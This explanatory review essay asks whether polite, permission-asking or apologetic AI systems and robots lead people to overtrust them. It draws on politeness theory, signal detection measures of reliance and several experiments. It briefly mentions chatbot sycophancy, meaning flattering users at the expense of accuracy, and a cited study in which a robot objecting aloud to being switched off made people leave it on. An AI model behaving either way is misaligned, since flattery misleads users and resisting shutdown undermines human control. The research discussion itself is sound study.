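# Does asking permission make people overtrust AI systems that behave politely?

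## What it means to trust a machine too much

Overtrust in automation means trusting or relying on a machine more than its competence warrants. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, encountered the problem in aircraft, ships and factories. It now also arises with robots, programs that help doctors read scans, and chatbots. Many of these systems imitate human courtesy by asking before they act, giving reasons for their suggestions and apologising for mistakes. Designers have good reasons for these habits, since a permission prompt gives the user a chance to stop a bad action. But courtesy might also raise people's trust even when the system is wrong as often as before.

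Testing that possibility requires careful wording, because in everyday speech people mix up how they feel about a machine, what they do with it and how good it is.

### Trust, reliance and competence

Much of the research builds on Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". By this definition, using a machine takes no trust if nothing bad can follow from its failure.

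Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Someone with no alternative may also have to rely on a system they trust very little. Competence is how often the system is right on a given task.

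Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities, distrust falls short of them, and both cause harm. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

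A person's trust can also be well calibrated on average but too high in some situations and too low in others. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how much trust changes when the system's competence changes, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver who trusts lane-keeping on a dry motorway but takes the wheel in snow has specific trust. Courtesy looks least useful here, because a polite tone that stays the same whether the system is right or wrong doesn't help the user tell which it is.

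Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting automation into performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Between people, purpose corresponds to goodwill. Manners may affect trust because a considerate machine can look well-intentioned, and one that gives reasons can look as if it works by a sound method, without any change in how often it is right. Purpose and process are legitimate grounds for trust, so courtesy that conveys true information about either helps the user. But people can come to trust a machine too much when they infer its performance from its purpose or process.

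### The courtesies, and why they count as politeness

Courtesy here means polite wording, attentiveness (such as waiting for a suitable moment instead of interrupting), permission requests, explanations and apologies. These terms describe a system's output and its timing, so calling a message an apology does not imply that the system feels remorse.

Linguists group asking permission, hedging, giving reasons and apologising together because each softens an imposition. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, compared English with Tamil and with Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and found strikingly similar devices in all three. They explained these devices through "face", a person's public self-image, which includes a wish for approval and a wish to be free from interference. A request threatens that freedom. "Could you" and "perhaps" leave the hearer some room to refuse, an apology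 admits the intrusion, and a reason treats the hearer as a partner who would agree if they knew the facts. Robin Lakoff had offered a simpler scheme in a 1973 essay, *The logic of politeness* (published in Portuguese as *A lógica da polidez; ou, Cuidando da sua linguagem*, 2022). Its three rules are "don't impose", "give options" and "make the hearer feel good". Asking permission follows from the first and hedging from the second.

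Lakoff also noticed that asking permission can give the hearer little real choice. Someone who says "May I ask how much you paid for that vase?" has already asked the question, so the hearer only appears free to refuse it.

Ordinary readers rate most of these devices as the theory predicts. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) had five people rate each of more than 10,000 requests from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. On their scale, the average request scores 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Among Wikipedia requests, those with "could you" or "would you" averaged 0.47, those with an apology 0.36, those with a hedge only 0.14, and direct questions −0.27. Requests with "please" averaged 0.49 when the word came mid-sentence and −0.30 when it came at the start, where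 it tends to introduce an order. The study did not test whether giving reasons sounds polite, so the case for counting explanations as politeness rests on the theory.

Applying these ideas about people to machines requires some caution. In *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction*, Bar-Or, Regev and colleagues (2022) doubted that "face" suits software, because the concept may be too strong for dealings with a computer and relies on speech, while much of what software does is wordless. They preferred Lakoff's rules, which cover actions as well as words. An update that restarts a computer without asking breaks the rule "don't impose", however polite its message is. Courtesy in software can therefore change what the user is able to do as well as how the system sounds.

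A permission request differs from an invitation. In a permission request, the system proposes an action of its own and waits for approval, as when an email assistant displays "Shall I send this?" In an invitation, the system politely asks the user to do something, as when an evacuation robot displays "Please follow me". Saying yes is reliance in both cases, but refusing has different effects. A user who refuses the permission request stops the email from being sent, while a user who refuses the invitation still has to find a way out of the building. The permission request gives the user a veto, whereas the invitation may only add polite wording to advice the user could have ignored anyway. Results for one do not automatically apply to the other, and the experiments in which people decide whether to follow an evacuation robot concern invitations. A permission request also doesn't have to be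 polite. "Delete file? Y/N" requests permission without any polite wording, so an experiment that adds a permission prompt and polite wording together cannot show which one caused any effect.

### Why questionnaires are not enough

Suppose the users of a polite assistant rate their trust at 5.8 out of 7, and the users of a curt but equally competent one rate theirs at 5.1. Courtesy has raised trust, but we can't tell which group's trust is better calibrated, because a rating on a seven-point scale can't be compared directly with a rate of correct answers. The polite assistant's users may trust it too much, or the curt assistant's users may trust it too little.

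Trust ratings are also a poor guide to what people will do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Lee and See report an older result for automation whose reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers, even though high scorers would be expected to miss more.

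Behaviour gives a better measure, provided that the experimenter knows when the system is wrong. Careful and credulous users will both accept right advice, so the experimenter has to compare how they respond to wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is usually called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance. An experiment needs to measure the rates of both, because a user who rejects all advice will never over-rely on the system but does not show good judgement.

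A single act of misplaced reliance is weaker evidence of overtrust than it seems. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between an excursion and a dull drive to a place where they could check on the cat. The robot worked faultlessly until the fourth week, then failed on three consecutive days, and the imaginary cat died if the participant chose the excursion on all three. Trust rose quickly while the robot worked well, and participants checked less often. Choosing the excursion on those three days was not necessarily overtrust, because three weeks of perfect service is real evidence of competence, and a person can reason well from that record and still be unlucky. Ullrich and colleagues treat the decision to use the robot as a stand-in for trust, but they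 concede that habit or inattention could produce the same behaviour.

Agreement with a wrong recommendation is also ambiguous, because the user might have made the same mistake alone. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first, see the advice and then decide whether to change their answer. The experimenter can then count how often people who began with the right answer kept it despite wrong advice, and how often people who began with a wrong answer followed correct advice. However, people who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway than people who get the advice first, as most users of a chatbot or a guide robot do.

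### When more trust is not overtrust

In a hypothetical example, an assistant recommends one of two answers to each of many questions. Users of a plain version follow 80% of its right recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones. A courteous version makes the same recommendations, but its users follow 90% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones, so over-reliance is more than half again as high. Users of the courteous version might be worse at spotting errors, or they might just be more willing to accept any recommendation.

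Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, can tell these apart. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice by treating the share of right advice that people follow as the hit rate and the share of wrong advice that they follow as the false-alarm rate. Imagine that every recommendation gives the user some impression of soundness. Right recommendations feel sounder on average, but the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves, and the user accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. The distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations, is the user's ability to discriminate:

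d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the same formula to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. The criterion c measures the threshold separately and equals minus the average of the same two z values. It is zero for a neutral user and negative for one inclined to accept.

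The plain version has a d′ of 1.37 (z(0.80) = 0.842, z(0.30) = −0.524), and the courteous version has a d′ of 1.36 (z(0.90) = 1.282, z(0.47) = −0.075). The criterion fell from −0.16 to −0.60, so courtesy made people more willing to say yes but hardly changed their ability to tell whether the system was right or wrong.

Whether that harms anyone depends on how often the assistant is right. Each question has two possible answers, so users who reject a wrong recommendation answer correctly. If the assistant is right on 60 of 100 questions, users of the plain version follow 48 of the 60 right recommendations and reject 28 of the 40 wrong ones, which gives them 76 correct answers. The same calculation gives the other results.

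| | Plain version | Courteous version |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 30% | 47% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.37 | 1.36 |
| Criterion, c | −0.16 | −0.60 |
| Final accuracy if the system is right 60% of the time | 76% | 75% |
| Final accuracy if the system is right 80% of the time | 78% | 83% |

When the assistant is courteous, people accept 10 percentage points more of its good advice and 17 points more of its bad advice. This lowers accuracy by a point with the weaker assistant and raises it by about five with the stronger one. The two effects balance when 0.10 × p = 0.17 × (1 − p), where p is the system's competence, which gives a p of about 63%. More trust is therefore not necessarily overtrust, even when it leads people to accept more wrong advice.

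When both kinds of error are equally harmful, the theory puts the best criterion at the natural logarithm of (1 − p)/p, divided by d′, where p is the probability that the assistant is right. For an assistant that is right 60% of the time, this is about −0.30, and the courteous version makes its users too trusting. At 80%, the best criterion is about −1.0, and even users of the courteous version are too suspicious. If following a wrong recommendation does five times the harm of rejecting a right one, as it might when the recommendation is to delete something, courtesy improves outcomes only when the assistant is right more than about 89% of the time.

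*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that common measures such as accuracy and agreement rates can conceal a shift in the threshold. With the weaker assistant, for example, accuracy falls by one point while users become much more compliant. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise separates how often people follow a system from how well they distinguish between situations. A courtesy could in principle improve the second. An explanation that exposes a faulty step, for example, would raise d′.

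People often start out suspicious of AI advice. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. When it contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Those rates imply a d′ of only about 0.43 and a criterion strongly biased towards rejecting the advice. The AI was right in only about 62% of these disagreements, so its overall accuracy overstates how reliable it was when its advice could change a person's answer.

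Whether more trust would have helped people depended on the dataset. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, so accepting more of its advice would have helped them. In a test of judging whether book reviews were favourable, people scored 88% alone and the AI 84%. Their readiness to accept advice was already close to neutral, and they needed to get better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

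## Three views of what courtesy does to trust

Courtesy could make users more willing to accept a system's advice, help them tell good advice from bad, or have little effect on either. Researchers who think courtesy inflates trust draw mostly on experiments in which people treat computers as if they were people. Those who think it supports good judgement focus on what users can do when a system asks permission or gives a reason, and they borrow from research on courts and police. Support for the third view comes from decades of human factors research measuring trust in machines, much of which suggests that how well a machine works matters more than its manners.

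### Courtesy inflates trust

In the early 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began repeating experiments from social psychology with a computer in place of one of the people. They called the resulting theory "computers are social actors". In *Social and Natural Interfaces*, Nass and Reeves (1997) made the strong claim that "all people expect computers to obey a wide range of social and natural rules".

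In one of the experiments, on politeness, people who had worked with a computer tutor rated it more favorably in its presence than away from it, as Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) recount. A trust questionnaire may therefore measure users' politeness instead of their trust when the system being rated asks the questions. But the experiment did not vary how polite the computer was, so the theory needs further steps before it can explain overtrust.

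Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, described such behaviour as mindless, a term they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer. Her photocopier study suggested that people sometimes grant a request because they are given a reason, even an empty one. On this account, users know that a computer has no feelings, but a cue such as its use of language triggers a habit they learned among people, and they don't stop to ask whether it fits. If that is right, reminding users that an assistant is only a program should give them little protection.

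Social habits lead to overtrust only if people also take manners as evidence of ability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) describes two experiments that suggest they do. In one, Nass and colleagues labelled a television that showed only news or only entertainment a "specialist" and one that showed both a "generalist". Participants rated the specialist set as more informative and as superior in its field, so the label alone changed how good they thought it was. In the other, the humanoid robot Pepper used either warm or cold language. People liked it better when its language was warm, and the warmth offset the bad impression that its errors made. This comes close to what this view describes, although liking a robot is different from relying on it.

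The view also holds that a polite request is hard to refuse. In Brown and Levinson's theory, refusing someone threatens their wish for approval, so people who apply the rules of politeness to a machine should hesitate to refuse it too. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants were more likely to leave the small humanoid robot NAO on if it objected aloud to being switched off. But leaving a robot on does almost no harm, whereas following bad advice may do a great deal. People also tend to behave less generously towards artificial agents than towards other people, which suggests they might refuse a machine's request more easily than a person's.

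If courtesy inflates trust, users of a courteous system should follow more of its advice, both right and wrong, than users of a curt system that errs equally often. In signal detection terms, they should have a lower criterion for accepting advice but about the same d′, the measure of how well they tell right advice from wrong.

### Courtesy supports judgement

Suppose an assistant proposes to delete 40 old drafts and waits for approval. The user recognises that one of the files, despite its name, is the only signed copy of a contract. If the assistant had not asked, it would have deleted the file before the user looked. The permission request gave the user a veto and a moment to check.

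Reasons can also help if they are specific enough to be proved wrong. If the assistant explains that nobody has opened the drafts for two years, a user who opened one last week can spot the mistake. An apology can point out an error that the user might otherwise miss, so the user can be more careful with similar tasks while still trusting the system elsewhere. Many pilots prefer what aviation researchers call management by consent, in which automation may act only after the operator approves.

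How much a veto is worth depends on how often people check before they answer. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are right, k the share of requests that the user really checks, and q the chance that a check exposes a bad action. If the user approves everything else, the share of all proposals that are bad and still go ahead is

(1 − p)(1 − kq)

Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and the user checks half of its requests and catches 80% of the bad actions among them. Of every 100 proposed actions, ten are bad and six of those go ahead. If the user checks only one request in ten, about nine go ahead, and if the user never checks, all ten do. The two views are therefore compatible, because a permission request gives the user a chance to veto a bad action, but a considerate system may also make checking feel unnecessary.

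Supporters of courteous design can also draw on research into procedural justice, which studies how people judge whether authorities reach decisions fairly. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker began this work in the 1970s. They distinguished control over a decision from control over the process, such as the chance to present evidence to a judge, and thought people valued control over the process because it made a good outcome more likely.

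The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind found that this explanation was incomplete. In Tyler's 1984 survey of criminal defendants, fair treatment predicted satisfaction with the courts better than either the outcome of the case or the fairness of that outcome. Tyler and Lind argued that people also value respect and being heard for their own sake, because this treatment shows how an authority regards them and the groups they belong to. MacCoun reviewed the research that followed in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005). Studies of settings such as lawsuits, policing and taxation in North America, Europe and Asia had found that people care greatly about the process even when the outcome goes against them.

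By analogy, people might accept automation more readily when it asks for their approval. Perceived fairness seems to matter most to people who are unsure whether they can trust an authority. Users of a new AI system are unsure in the same way, so the effect could be large for them.

But readier acceptance is good only when the decisions deserve it. MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword", since people who feel that an authority has treated them fairly may put up with results they ought to contest. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, some participants could give their opinion before the experimenter set their work goals, some could give it only afterward, and some could not give it at all. Those who spoke too late to change the goals still judged the procedure fairer than did those who had no say. A confirmation box that has no effect on what the software does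 might win goodwill in the same way.

Defenders of permission requests can reasonably reply that a litigant may speak but the judge decides, whereas a user who withholds permission stops the action. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, the user controls the decision as well as having a say in the process. Anyone can test whether that control is real by refusing and seeing what happens. Consulting the user can also improve the decision, because the user may know something the system doesn't, as with the signed contract. The reply doesn't extend to invitations or advice, which carry no veto. And the research on courts shows that fair treatment makes people more willing to accept decisions, not that it makes them better at spotting wrong ones. The case that permission requests help users spot wrong decisions has to rest on the veto and on the content of the reasons.

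If courtesy helps people judge an AI's actions, they should approve about as many right actions as before and fewer wrong ones, so d′ should rise. The benefit should disappear when the AI gives an uninformative reason or when the user lacks the time or knowledge to check. Polite wording that gives people neither a veto nor useful information should have very little effect.

### Competence and situation matter more

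One view is that manners affect trust mainly at the start, when users have little else to go on. As they gain experience, they judge the system by its record. People use machines to get things done, so a navigation aid that keeps sending them to the wrong street will soon lose their trust, even if it apologises. Time pressure or a lack of alternatives can also outweigh manners.

The main support comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) compared a robot's performance, such as its reliability and rate of false alarms, with its other attributes, such as its personality, how close it stood and how human it seemed. In studies that reported correlations, performance correlated with trust at 0.34. The other attributes correlated at only 0.03, and the confidence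 interval included zero.

The experiments Hancock and colleagues pooled showed a smaller gap between the effects of performance and other attributes. Measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, the effect was 0.71 for performance and 0.47 for other attributes. If trust ratings form a bell curve, the average person in the higher-trust group trusted the robot more than 76% of the other group did when performance varied, and more than 68% did when other attributes varied. Only two experiments measured the effect of performance, compared with eight for other attributes. Nearly all the studies had people rate their trust once, after a particular interaction, so they provide little evidence about reliance or about whether the influence of attributes fades.

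*Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), by Hancock and other co-authors, later updated the analysis. Robot-related factors still had more influence than user-related ones, according to a summary in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, but some user-related factors now mattered too. One was satisfaction with the interaction, which good manners might well increase.

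Xu and colleagues pooled 44 studies, with 4,147 participants, of how a robot's social cues affect trust. The overall effect was small. Language had a somewhat larger effect, but that estimate comes from only seven studies with 510 participants. Research on robots' language has compared warm with cold wording and dominant with compliant wording, so the category overlaps with courtesy but is broader.

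Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, pooled 592 results from 104 articles covering robots, virtual agents and AI embedded in other software. In this larger collection, trust was linked slightly more strongly to how human a system seemed than to how well it performed, although the confidence intervals overlap. To put the results on one scale, the table converts Hancock and colleagues' experimental results to correlations with the formula r = d/√(d² + 4), which assumes equal group sizes. Yu's figures are corrected for measurement error, which makes them a little higher than raw correlations.

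| Analysis | What varied | Correlation with trust, r |
|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, correlational studies | Performance | 0.34 |
| Hancock and colleagues, correlational studies | Other attributes | 0.03 |
| Hancock and colleagues, experiments | Performance | 0.33 |
| Hancock and colleagues, experiments | Other attributes | 0.23 |
| Xu and colleagues | All social cues | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| Xu and colleagues | Language | 0.22 |
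| Yu | Performance | 0.24 |
| Yu | Human-likeness | 0.32 |

So competence matters, but these results don't show that it dominates. The large gap appears only in Hancock and colleagues' correlational studies, all from 2010 or earlier. None of the analyses isolates politeness, permission requests or apologies, so a small average effect for "attributes" could include a large effect for one courtesy and none for another.

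*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) followed up the 2011 analysis with studies published between 2011 and mid-2020. It found the largest effect, 0.49 standard deviations, where users had to depend on a robot without knowing how competent it was, and concluded that designers should concentrate on performance. But the paper grouped the studies by the user's predicament, and several experiments in this group changed the robot's voice, gaze or dialogue. In one, a robot that made vulnerable comments gained more trust than one that made neutral comments, by 0.81 standard deviations. The finding therefore fits the view that social cues matter when competence is unknown at least as well as it fits the competence view. The differences between the groups were also not statistically significant.

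Yu's results pose another problem for the competence view. Trust correlated at 0.70 with how able people believed a system to be, but at only 0.24 with its performance. Some of that gap is an artefact, because people who rate both their trust and a system's ability on the same questionnaire tend to give similar answers. Even so, something other than performance could shape beliefs about ability, and those who think courtesy inflates trust would say it is manners. Performance also had a weaker link with trusting behaviour (0.14) than with trusting attitudes (0.28), though the difference was not statistically significant.

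The evidence on situational factors is also mixed. In Yu's analysis, social influence (the effect of other people's views and behaviour) had one of the strongest links with trust, at 0.57, but task complexity and risk had almost none, at 0.04 and 0.03. Situational factors may still affect reliance more than trust.

Cues unrelated to performance may also raise trust reliably, which is more worrying for a designer. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a meta-analysis of 65 articles, identified several such factors alongside reliability. It says the findings should help designers "elicit higher or lower levels of trust, as they require". A developer could use that knowledge to match trust to competence, or to sell a weak product. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) concludes that trust in AI depends on judgements of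 morality as well as performance, and varies between systems, people and contexts. If so, no single ranking of manners and competence is likely to hold everywhere.

The competence view predicts that changing a system's manners should alter reliance much less than changing its error rate, and that the effect of manners should shrink as users see more of the system's work. The meta-analyses have not settled this. Xu and colleagues found that newer studies did not tend to report smaller effects on trust, but a study's year is a poor proxy for one person's experience with one system. A proper test would follow the same users over time.

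### Where the views part

The three views imply different patterns of behaviour when a courteous system and a plain one have the same competence.

| If courtesy... | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination, d′ | With experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inflates trust | More | More | About the same | The effect lasts, because the habit is automatic |
| supports judgement | About the same | Less | Higher | The effect lasts while users keep checking |
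| matters less than competence and situation | Slightly more at most | Slightly more at most | About the same | The effect fades |

The simplest test is to vary a system's manners while holding its competence fixed, and record what people do. The best-known attempt is Parasuraman and Miller's experiment, which varied an automated aid's manners and reliability separately. If polite wording raises ratings but doesn't change behaviour, this supports the competence view. A change in behaviour would be evidence against that view, and users' responses to wrong advice would then show whether they had become more credulous or more discerning.

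The disagreement over permission requests depends on whether people check what they are approving. To test this, an experimenter has to plant bad actions among the good ones and count how many people stop them, preferably recording whether they looked at the details first. The experiment also needs a version of the system that acts without asking, since people may watch that version more closely and catch some of its errors by other means.

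Whether a reason or an apology should affect trust depends on the information it carries. Experimenters can compare a real explanation with a placebic one, a sentence that has the form of a reason but gives no relevant information. If both raise acceptance equally, people are responding to the form. An apology is informative when it follows a real error and identifies what went wrong. It should then make people more cautious about using the system for similar tasks until it improves. If trust recovers while the error rate stays the same, the apology has probably inflated trust, unless people had overreacted to the original error.

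A friendly chatbot may also agree with its users more often, which makes the effect of its tone harder to isolate. Warmth changes how an answer sounds, but sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, changes the answer itself and makes the chatbot less competent whenever the user is mistaken. An experiment that compares a warm, agreeable chatbot with a cool, candid one can't show which quality won people's trust. Separating the two takes four versions, with warm and neutral tones each paired with agreement and with candour. If people trust the warm, candid chatbot no more than the neutral, candid one, tone alone hasn't raised trust. If they trust it more and also follow more of its mistakes, its warm tone has led them to overtrust it even without sycophancy.

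## Does politeness raise trust when competence stays the same?

Since 2004, researchers have varied politeness and competence separately in experiments with an aid for diagnosing engine faults, a taxi-dispatching program and a robot dog, among others. The results conflict. In two of the experiments politeness made up for errors, but in two others people did better with the rude version.

### An aid that interrupts

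In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (2004), Parasuraman and Miller studied machines that have little or no personality and do work in which mistakes have serious consequences, where manners might seem irrelevant. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, used a flight simulation with an automated aid that advised them on engine faults. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time, and it was either patient or prone to interrupting.

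People performed better with the patient aid and trusted it more than the interruptive one. Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, highlights that people performed nearly as well with a patient aid that was right 60% of the time as with an interruptive aid that was right 80% of the time, so good etiquette seemed to make up for almost all of the 20-percentage-point difference in reliability.

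But the bad manners in this experiment were repeated interruptions, not impolite wording. Miller had complained in 2000 that many "intelligent" interfaces behaved like small children, interrupting people's work to show off what they could do. Even a politely worded interruption makes someone halfway through the engine readings stop, read the message and find their place again. A patient aid is easier to work with, so people would have reason to prefer it even if they never applied social habits to machines.

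Better performance is also not the same as overtrust. Users who accepted every diagnosis would be right 60% of the time with the weaker, patient aid and 80% of the time with the stronger, interruptive one. For that 20-point gap to close, users of the patient aid must have caught some of its mistakes, or users of the interruptive aid must have failed to benefit from some of its good advice. If users of the patient aid caught mistakes, the result supports the view that courtesy helps judgement, because people have more attention left for checking when nothing interrupts them.

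In a smaller experiment, *Could you be a little nicer?*, de Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2009) varied the tone of voice instead. They asked 14 people to monitor unmanned vehicles in a fire-fighting simulation and send them to rescue sites. An automated assistant recommended sites in a friendly or a rude voice, and was right 80% or 60% of the time. In the preliminary results, people were more accurate when the voice was rude.

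de Visser and colleagues also questioned participants during the task to find out how well they were following events. Awareness was lowest with the friendly assistant that was right only 60% of the time. That could mean that a pleasant voice made people less watchful with the assistant that most needed watching. It could also be chance, given the size of the sample.

### Praise, apology and blame

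Guyton set out to repeat the 2004 experiment with more people and to test whether its result held for an everyday task. The analysis covered 204 Clemson University students, who took part online from home. Some played a taxi dispatcher and had ten seconds to match the closest taxi and customer on a map. The others did the same task as a battlefield commander, with friendly and enemy units in place of taxis and customers.

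An automated aid either listed the possible pairs in random order, with their distances, or ranked them from best to worst. It was right 80% or 60% of the time. Each student completed four blocks of 50 trials, one for each combination of list type and reliability.

Courtesy appeared only in the feedback after each answer. The polite version praised correct answers and responded to wrong ones with messages such as "I'm sorry, that's incorrect, you will get the next one". The rude version confirmed correct answers without praise and blamed the student for wrong ones, as in "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare". The blame appeared in red with exclamation marks and the praise in green, so any effect could come from the colours as well as the words.

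| Measure | Polite feedback | Rude feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Total trust, taxi task (out of 400) | 225 | 224 |
| Total trust, battlefield task (out of 400) | 222 | 222 |
| Self-confidence without the aid (out of 100) | 66.7 | 62.8 |
| Self-reported reliance, ranked list (out of 100) | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| Accuracy, ranked list | 71.0% | 73.5% |
| Perceived workload (sum of six ratings) | 352 | 369 |

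Manners made almost no difference to total trust. Trust rose with competence, as the third view predicts, averaging 214 when the aid was right 60% of the time and 232 when it was right 80% of the time. Trust was also higher with the more helpful ranked list (238) than with the unsorted one (209).

But the total is a poor measure of trust in the aid, because one of the four questions it adds up asks how confident students are that they could succeed without the aid. That question measures self-confidence, which is a reason to rely on the aid less, yet Guyton treats the polite group's higher score on it as evidence that good etiquette raises trust. A student who came to trust the aid less and themselves more could have the same total as before. Something like this may have happened here, because the polite group reported more self-confidence and, with the ranked list, relied on the aid less.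 Equal totals therefore don't prove that trust in the aid stayed the same.

Students who received polite feedback may have relied on the aid less because the messages praised them and not the aid. People who read "great job" after every correct answer may conclude that they need less help. Guyton suggests that the rude group may have performed better because blame kept students alert or made them want to beat the machine, and because the blunter messages were quicker to read. Students who received rude feedback also rated the task as more important (14.9 versus 13.1 on a scale that summed three questions).

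The rude group relied more on the aid, without obvious harm to its scores. In half the blocks with a ranked list, the aid was right 80% of the time, and in the other half 60%, so a student who always picked the top pair would have scored about 70%. Both groups scored slightly higher than that.

catlab's *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance*, a later article from the same Clemson laboratory, links the rude version to more automation bias as well as more reliance. Automation bias is the habit of letting an automated cue replace one's own checking. The extra reliance improved performance with the most capable aid, which ranked the pairs and was right 80% of the time. Rudeness may have made people readier to accept advice, which pays off when the advice is usually good. The article describes the same design as the thesis, so the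 two probably report the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

If these results hold up, they contradict the view that courtesy inflates trust, because rudeness made people rely on the aid more. But Guyton's statistical tests overstate how certain the differences are. A student who relies heavily on the aid in one block will tend to do so in the next, so four blocks from one student provide less information than one block from each of four students. Each student saw only polite or only rude feedback, so a test comparing the two should have about 200 degrees of freedom for error, roughly one per student. The tests that use all four blocks have about 820, because they treat each block as though it came from a different student.

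A rough correction divides the test statistic, F, by a factor that depends on m, the number of blocks per student in the test, and ρ, the correlation between blocks from the same student:

corrected F ≈ F / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With about 200 degrees of freedom, F must exceed 3.89 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.05, meaning that a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time if manners had no effect). The test on reliance used two blocks per student and gave an F of 5.18, which falls below the threshold if ρ is more than about 0.33. The limit is about 0.28 for accuracy with the ranked list (F = 4.99, two blocks) and about 0.21 for self-confidence (F = 6.31, four blocks). When people answer the same question several times within one session, their answers usually agree more closely than that, so all three differences could be due to chance.

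### A robot dog that pays attention

The strongest evidence that a considerate machine can win unearned trust comes from an experiment on attentiveness. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students work with a robot dog that a hidden researcher steered remotely. The student and the dog took turns searching an outdoor area for cubes, some of which carried the key to a two-word code. The competent dog found the useful cubes, while the incompetent one found only one of them and otherwise found nothing or stopped at useless cubes.

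The researchers varied attentiveness separately. The attentive dog followed the student around during the student's turns. It ran and hopped in place when the student found a useful cube, and shook its head and then lowered it when the cube was useless. The inattentive dog kept its distance and did not react.

Each student then solved nine puzzles by choosing the missing shape in a pattern. For each puzzle, the dog walked to one of four answers and stood beside it before the student answered. The dog picked the right answer to the first three puzzles, which were easy, and wrong answers to five of the harder ones. Every student saw the same recommendations, so the dog's competence was constant. The researchers had warned students that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes, but they gave no feedback on anyone's answers.

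Manor and colleagues counted how many of the dog's five wrong answers each student copied. Students whose dog had searched badly copied more wrong answers if the dog was attentive than if it was inattentive (p = 0.05). Attentiveness made no detectable difference among students whose dog had searched well. An interaction test of whether the effect of attentiveness depended on competence gave p = 0.035.

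A trust questionnaire showed the same pattern more clearly (p < 0.001 for the interaction). In interviews, 68% of students with the incompetent but attentive dog described high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those whose dog was neither competent nor attentive. One student excused the attentive dog's errors: "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time".

This experiment tests overtrust more directly than the Clemson one because it measures what people do when the machine is wrong. But the behavioural result is fragile. The 80 students were split across four conditions, so each condition had only about 20, and a single puzzle changed a student's score by 20 percentage points. The most important comparison only just reaches statistical significance.

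Manor and colleagues also found that students with the incompetent but attentive dog copied about as many wrong answers as students with a competent one. They conclude that attentiveness fully compensated for incompetence, but failing to detect a difference between such small groups doesn't establish that they were equal. Because the analysis covered only wrong recommendations, it doesn't show whether attentiveness made students accept more recommendations of any kind or made them worse at spotting errors.

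Another problem with the design is that the dog's attentive behaviour may have earned trust partly because it contained real evidence of competence. The dog hopped at useful cubes and shook its head at useless ones, so even the "incompetent" attentive dog, which searched poorly, judged every one of the student's finds correctly. A student could sensibly take those reactions as a sign of ability, and one did say that the dog's responsiveness showed "how sophisticated it is".

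In this experiment, both courtesy and success at a different task led students to trust the dog too much. Students whose dog had searched well for cubes copied its wrong answers to logic puzzles whether or not it was attentive, although that skill is weak evidence of skill at puzzles. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was not specific enough.

The result doesn't apply to permission requests, because the dog never spoke or asked for approval before it acted. Following people around doesn't let them check or veto a proposed action, and some might find it a nuisance.

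### Polite robots get better ratings
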